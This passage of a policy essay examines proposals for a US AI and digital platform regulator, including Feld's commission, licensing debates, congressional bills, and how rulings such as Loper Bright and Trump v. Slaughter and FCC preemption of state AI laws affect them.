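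The criticism about capture applies more to Altman's agency, and the one about expertise applies more to Feld's. An agency that licensed only a handful of frontier developers would be narrow, and those developers could lobby it constantly. Feld's broader agency would cover hospitals, banks and telephone carriers. It would hear from many industries with conflicting interests, so a few AI companies would find it harder to control, but it would need to know far more.

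Feld's proposal offers only partial protection against capture. Independent antitrust enforcers could still sue a company that had won over its regulator, but they could do little if the agency ignored biased medical software, since that is not a competition problem. The kind of lawsuits Hawley wanted would help victims who know what happened to them, but the patients in Feld's medical example may never find out. Garcia and colleagues wanted the regulator to be free to waive requirements to balance the interests of early leaders and new entrants. A good regulator could use that freedom to help start-ups, but if the agency were captured, it could exempt an early leader such as OpenAI instead.

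Staffing the agency would also be difficult. Haugen told the Senate that the only people trained to analyse Facebook's systems had learned to do so inside Facebook. Feld took this as a reason to build expertise in government, and it is a good one. But at first the agency might have to hire from the companies it regulates, and some of those people may hope to go back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired Altman's hearing, thought the companies would "run circles around" an agency that didn't have enough money and scientists.

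### Tom Wheeler's agency without licences

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who wrote the foreword to Feld's 2019 book, also wants an AI agency and rejects licensing as the way to run it. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the standards and the new agency but drop the licence.

Feld fears that licensing will burden small developers of specialised tools, while Wheeler fears that licensing only the most powerful models will leave everyone else unsupervised and give a few large companies a "golden ticket". The FCC issues more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, broadcasters gradually weakened the public duties attached to their licences but kept the protection from competition. Other people ignored the rules. One pirate radio station that the FCC shut down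 consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler likewise expects "pirate AI", since anyone can download an open model and alter it.

AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* similarly argues that attempts to restrict advanced AI to licensed organisations benefit only the companies already in the lead.

The comparison with radio is weaker than Wheeler suggests. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler's preferred model is the FCC's certification of devices that give off radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, had to meet a standard for its effects but not for its design. A certificate that a product must have before it goes on sale works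 much like a licence that is open to all. Wheeler disagrees with Altman more about who must meet the standards than about whether government should check a product in advance.

Wheeler would apply standards for AI's effects to every provider, and industry and civil society would help write them. These standards would cover the harms Feld associates with boring AI, most of which Altman's threshold would miss. They could also recreate the problem Feld worries about if a university had to meet standards written with a chatbot company in mind. Both Wheeler and Feld imply that the requirements should vary by use, which again demands a lot of expertise from the agency.

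### Feld on catastrophe, and the calls to slow down

Whether to license frontier models depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and Feld says very little about that. In the June 2023 post, he endorses the view of Mark MacCarthy, another writer on technology policy, that the debate should focus less on "highly unlikely AI apocalypse scenarios" and more on practical benefits and problems. Feld gives no argument of his own that these scenarios are highly unlikely. A week later, Garcia and colleagues took the more cautious view that government needed to reduce the risk of human extinction even if the probability was low, but that this "cannot be the only priority". Their position is easier to defend, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a lot of precaution.

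The opinions of people in the industry have since become harder to dismiss. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman answered that tests and audits mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause". In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower development at the frontier. Their calls are better evidence of real concern than a request for licences, because a slowdown would cost the companies sales and investment, though they do not prove that catastrophe is likely. Feld's account of Facebook suggests some caution even here, because a slowdown that bound every company could also protect whichever one was ahead.

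If the leaders are right about the danger, Feld's order of priorities and part of his method look mistaken. He wants an agency that can respond to problems "no one could have anticipated until we gained more experience". That works for a biased medical tool, which a regulator can correct or withdraw, but it would not work for a disaster that left no chance to correct anything. For the few models that could cause such a disaster, the government would need some power to stop training or release in advance, and Altman's proposed licence is one way to provide it.

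Even a strong American agency could not slow AI development everywhere. Altman warned Welch that rules that held back American companies might let China move ahead. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a bargain in which the United States would lift its trade restrictions on Chinese AI and both countries would agree to limit how fast they develop the technology. According to the paper, the more firmly the United States is committed to holding China back, the less reason China has to accept. An agency of the kind Feld wants could check whether American companies were keeping to such an agreement, but the president and Congress would have to make it.

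## How would the agency be built, and could it work under current US law?

Feld and Lisa Macpherson, Public Knowledge's policy director, give the most detailed design for the agency in *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, which the group released in April 2025. They recommend an independent commission like the FCC, in which several members, usually from both parties, vote on rules and cases. Traditionally, the president could dismiss a member of an independent commission only for a good cause such as neglect of duty.

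In 2019, Feld left it to Congress to choose between a new agency and an existing one. He and Macpherson now prefer a new agency under a new statute, "difficult as it is", to stretching an existing law or agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025).

### The 2025 design

The commission would have broad powers over competition and consumer protection and do its own research. In its announcement of the paper, Public Knowledge said the commission would set standards, impose remedies, monitor companies and take offenders to court. It would coordinate with existing agencies, which would keep their powers. Feld added that the Justice Department and the FTC had spent five years suing Google and Meta, with more litigation to come. He said the largest platforms could outlast any person or state that tried to regulate them.

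The paper grew out of listening sessions and a workshop in July 2024 with 25 specialists in law, technology and policy, including Tom Wheeler, Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen and NTIA official Emma Llansó. The participants did not all want the same kind of agency. They thought independent commissions tend to follow procedure closely, especially when members of the minority party are present. An executive agency, which answers directly to the president, might act faster but have trouble balancing its authority with that of other agencies. Some suggested a research body, like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that would publish standards and findings but could not enforce them.

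According to Broadband Breakfast, the participants broadly agreed that a new regulator needs rulemaking, enforcement and research powers, perhaps like those of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. A body that only does research, similar to the authority Clough proposed in 2018, would not be enough. The participants disagreed about whether to move privacy from the FTC to the new agency. Feld and Macpherson's own proposal is a commission, though they were unsure about its structure and its chances in Congress.

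The commission would oversee generative AI. In *Annotated Bibliography*, a survey of proposals for a digital regulator, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) note that Feld and Macpherson would put platforms and AI tools under the same agency. They also note that Feld and Macpherson emphasize gathering information, both through the commission's own research and by giving outside researchers access to data. Such research is well suited to finding hidden harms such as bias in medical tools, because a researcher with enough records could detect a pattern that individual patients cannot see.

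Mark MacCarthy, whose views on catastrophe Feld had endorsed, would separate the regulation of digital industries from the supervision of companies that sell general-purpose AI. In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) supports a regulator for social media, search, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology, which would also police AI in those industries. It could act if marketplace sellers used pricing software to collude, for example, or require a social network to assess the risks of AI-generated misinformation. If Congress also wanted to supervise general-purpose AI companies, MacCarthy would give that job to a different agency, whose staff would need great skill in machine learning but less knowledge of particular businesses.

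MacCarthy's division is simple, but it leaves the hardest problem unresolved. His digital regulator would not cover a model that a company sells to hospitals and banks, and he takes no position on whether a second agency should exist. Feld and Macpherson's single agency could cover that model if Congress wrote AI into the statute.

Prem Trivedi of New America, a Washington think tank, raised a different concern at the paper's launch event on 28 April 2025. Speaking for himself, he was "genuinely compelled by aspects of the proposal, and doubtfully concerned about others", according to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025). He thought the proposal's supporters should explicitly address gaps in privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness, and that the FTC would need clearer privacy and cybersecurity powers even if Congress created the commission.

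### Two bills in Congress

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022. Peter Welch of Vermont, then a House member, introduced a nearly identical bill that Public Knowledge said drew on concepts from Feld's 2019 book. After Welch moved to the Senate in 2023, he and Bennet reintroduced the bill that May.

The 2023 version mentions AI directly. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* defines a digital platform as an intermediary between consumers, or between consumers and businesses, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". This definition comes closer to covering chatbots than Feld's 2019 definition did, although "intermediary" still fits poorly for a system that writes its own answers.

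The bill's toughest provisions fit chatbots less well. The commission would consider special rules for "systemically important" platforms, including audits of their algorithms and public assessments of the risks of harmful content. To qualify, a platform must have significant engagement among its users, such as groups or shared posts. Facebook has this, but a company whose customers each talk privately to a chatbot may not, however many customers it has. Congress would need to change this test if it wanted the commission to supervise the largest AI developers closely.

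Five commissioners would run the agency, with no more than three from one party. They would favor hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science, and their budget would rise from $100 million to $500 million over about four years. They could fine a company up to 15 percent of its annual worldwide revenue. An 18-person council, including six people from the platforms, would propose technical standards. The council would take six months to a year over each proposal and the commission another 45 to 90 days, so a standard could take 15 months. That is slow for AI, but the commission could bypass the council and make a rule in the ordinary way.

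The Bennet-Welch summary contains no licensing requirement. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, included one in the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which they introduced in the Senate in 2023. Their commission would promote competition, protect consumers and their privacy, and strengthen national security. Dominant platforms would need a federal licence, which the commission could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. Unlike Altman's proposed licence, this one would depend on a company's position as a platform and not on what its models can do. A university laboratory would not need one, and neither would a small company with a dangerous model.

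Neither bill advanced, and Lenhart and Ramzanali list no version of either after 2023. But the Online Privacy Act, which would create a separate privacy agency, returned to the House in 2026.

### Judges and the wording of the statute

Feld's method depends on Congress giving an agency a broad command and letting its experts work out the details. The Supreme Court made that harder in June 2024, when it ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading.

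Suppose Congress bans "unfair" automated decisions, and the new commission rules that it is unfair to sell diagnostic software without testing it on uninsured patients. A manufacturer sues, arguing that "unfair" covers only deliberate discrimination. Under *Chevron*, the commission would have won if the word was ambiguous and the commission's reading was reasonable. Now the judge decides which reading is best, and may find the commission's expertise persuasive but doesn't have to defer to it.

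Writers disagree about how much *Loper Bright* changes. AEI (2024) agreed with a colleague's warning that the ruling would threaten FCC initiatives that relied on ambiguous language. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, reads the decision more mildly, as the Court declaring its independence from the president rather than trying to destroy the administrative state.

The milder reading of *Loper Bright* has some merit for an agency that does not yet exist, because Congress could write an AI statute with the decision in mind, whereas the FCC has to apply a 1934 law to the internet. The Court accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Bennet and Welch's bill includes such a grant, which would let the commission define by rule which nationwide economic, social or political effects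 make a platform systemically important.

That solution has limits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. A rule that kept a leading AI model off the market would probably count. Congress would therefore have to name the agency's strongest powers, such as testing a model before release or ordering its withdrawal. Feld is right that legislators cannot list every use of AI, but they can list the agency's powers without doing so. The agency's authority would be in doubt only if a new problem required a power Congress had not listed.

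In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court also ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose fines for fraud, because the accused have a right to a jury. Feld and Macpherson's commission would bring enforcement actions in court. This largely avoids the problem but gives up some of the speed that makes an agency attractive.

### The president's power to fire commissioners

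A dispute that began a few weeks before the paper appeared did more damage to the 2025 design. On 18 March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because he disagreed with their policies. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

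On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the FTC powers that the Court treated as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. Feld and Macpherson want their commission to have at least two of these powers. Congress could still create it with five members from two parties, but the president could almost certainly fire any of them at will.

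The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

The ruling strengthens the case for the research body that some participants suggested in 2024. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Congress could perhaps give AI research to an independent office that reported to it, and leave enforcement to an agency under the president. But the most useful research requires data that companies would prefer not to share. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a command from Congress against private parties, and an order to hand over data might qualify. Congress might therefore be unable to give a research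 office both independence and the power to demand data.

Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority for important decisions. If four of five commissioners had to approve a rule and no party held more than three seats, at least one member from outside the majority would have to agree. The president could respond by firing the minority members and not replacing them, leaving the commission unable to act.

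The effect of that deadlock would depend on the kind of regulation Congress had chosen. A deadlocked commission would block every new model if companies needed a licence to release one, but none if they could release models unless the commission objected. Feld's approach is mostly of the second kind, so a president who disliked AI regulation could defeat it by leaving seats empty.

A president could also use the agency against opponents. Public Knowledge's *No One Wins Under the Unitary Executive Theory* (2025), written before the ruling, describes how the FTC, after the dismissals, investigated Media Matters, a non-profit that had reported on advertisements beside antisemitic posts on X. A federal court blocked the investigation after finding that the FTC had acted in retaliation. A regulator of platforms and chatbots would have many more such opportunities, because it would supervise the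 services through which people get news and argue about politics. Feld described the government's role in public debate as "one of the most challenging areas of government policy" in *Testimony of Harold Feld* (2025), prepared for a Senate hearing on official pressure on technology companies.

The majority had a serious counterargument. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, so if the president can't either, no elected official is fully responsible for what the agency does. But after *Slaughter*, a commission loses most of its independence and is still fairly slow. It continues to vote publicly, and minority-party members can write dissents if the president leaves them in place. An executive agency with one head now looks like a stronger alternative to a commission than it did when Feld and Macpherson wrote.

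### The FCC and state AI laws

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency might be able to preempt some of those laws. Feld responded in a September post for Public Knowledge, which Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) attributes to him.

Feld's argument starts from the rule that an agency can preempt the states only where it has authority to regulate. Carr relied mainly on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids state laws that prevent a company from providing a "telecommunications service". That term covers services such as ordinary telephone calls, which carry a customer's message without changing it. A chatbot is not a telecommunications service, and a federal appeals court has ruled that the broadband connection that carries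 its answers is not one either.

The FCC can sometimes act on matters closely connected to its direct powers, but Feld thinks AI is too remote for that as well. He cites a case in which judges refused to let the FCC require anti-copying technology in television equipment, because the agency's power over a broadcast ended once the signal arrived.

In 2018 an earlier Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, gave up most of the FCC's authority over broadband because he opposed regulating it, and he also tried to stop the states from regulating it. Courts rejected his attempt to block the states because the FCC had given up that authority, an irony Feld particularly enjoys.

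Blair Levin, an analyst at the research firm New Street, reached the same conclusion about AI in a note to investors (Communications Daily, *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI*, 2025). But Feld goes too far when he writes that AI "doesn't touch a telecommunications service anywhere". His own 2023 examples included neural networks that help telephone carriers manage their traffic. If a state banned such a system and a carrier could not run its telephone service without it, the FCC would have a plausible claim under Section 253.

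The FCC's formal question was closer to that case than Carr's speeches were. The agency asked whether state AI laws were "effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications services, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025). The attorneys general, from both parties, told the FCC that ruling against state AI laws would exceed its authority. Feld's argument is much stronger for the laws that matter most to AI developers, such as state safety rules for general-purpose models, because those laws have no direct connection with telephone service.

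### Would a statute still be worth having?

Academic interest in a new regulator has grown while the bills have stalled. On 25 February 2026, George Washington University and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a meeting for people who had proposed one, and Feld took part. Afterwards, in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) listed the questions they thought still needed work. These included whether a commission or a single director would fare better after the recent court rulings, how an agency could keep working through a change of president, whether it should license companies or test models before release, and whether industry fees could fund it. The organisers did not ask participants to endorse any answer, so the list is not evidence that Feld has changed his mind about licensing.

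*Slaughter* weakens the case for a commission much more than the case for a statute. When a president uses informal requests to influence the release of AI models, the public may not know what the government asked for, and a company that complies has no order to challenge in court. An agency acting under a statute has to publish its rules, give reasons for them and defend them in court. The president can replace the agency's leaders but cannot repeal their legal duties. These limits work, but incompletely. In the Media Matters case, the court stopped the investigation only after it had done some harm.

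As Feld's preemption post helps show, a statute would also create a risk by giving the new agency the authority over AI that the FCC lacks. A president who wanted to override state laws could appoint people to write weak federal rules and then argue that the states must not go beyond them.

According to a summary of *Preemption Isn't Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI* (2026), Nat Purser of Public Knowledge proposes that federal law displace state law only on particular issues, and only where it provides strong protection on those issues. This is consistent with Feld's 2019 view that preemption should never be the default. After *Slaughter*, Congress would do better to write this condition into the statute than to leave it to the agency. States could then keep stricter rules even if a president filled the agency with opponents of regulation.

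Congress would also find it hard to correct a mistake. Justice Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any attempt to take back an agency's powers, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress could create an AI agency with a simple majority and a willing president, but would need that two-thirds vote to abolish it if a later president objected.
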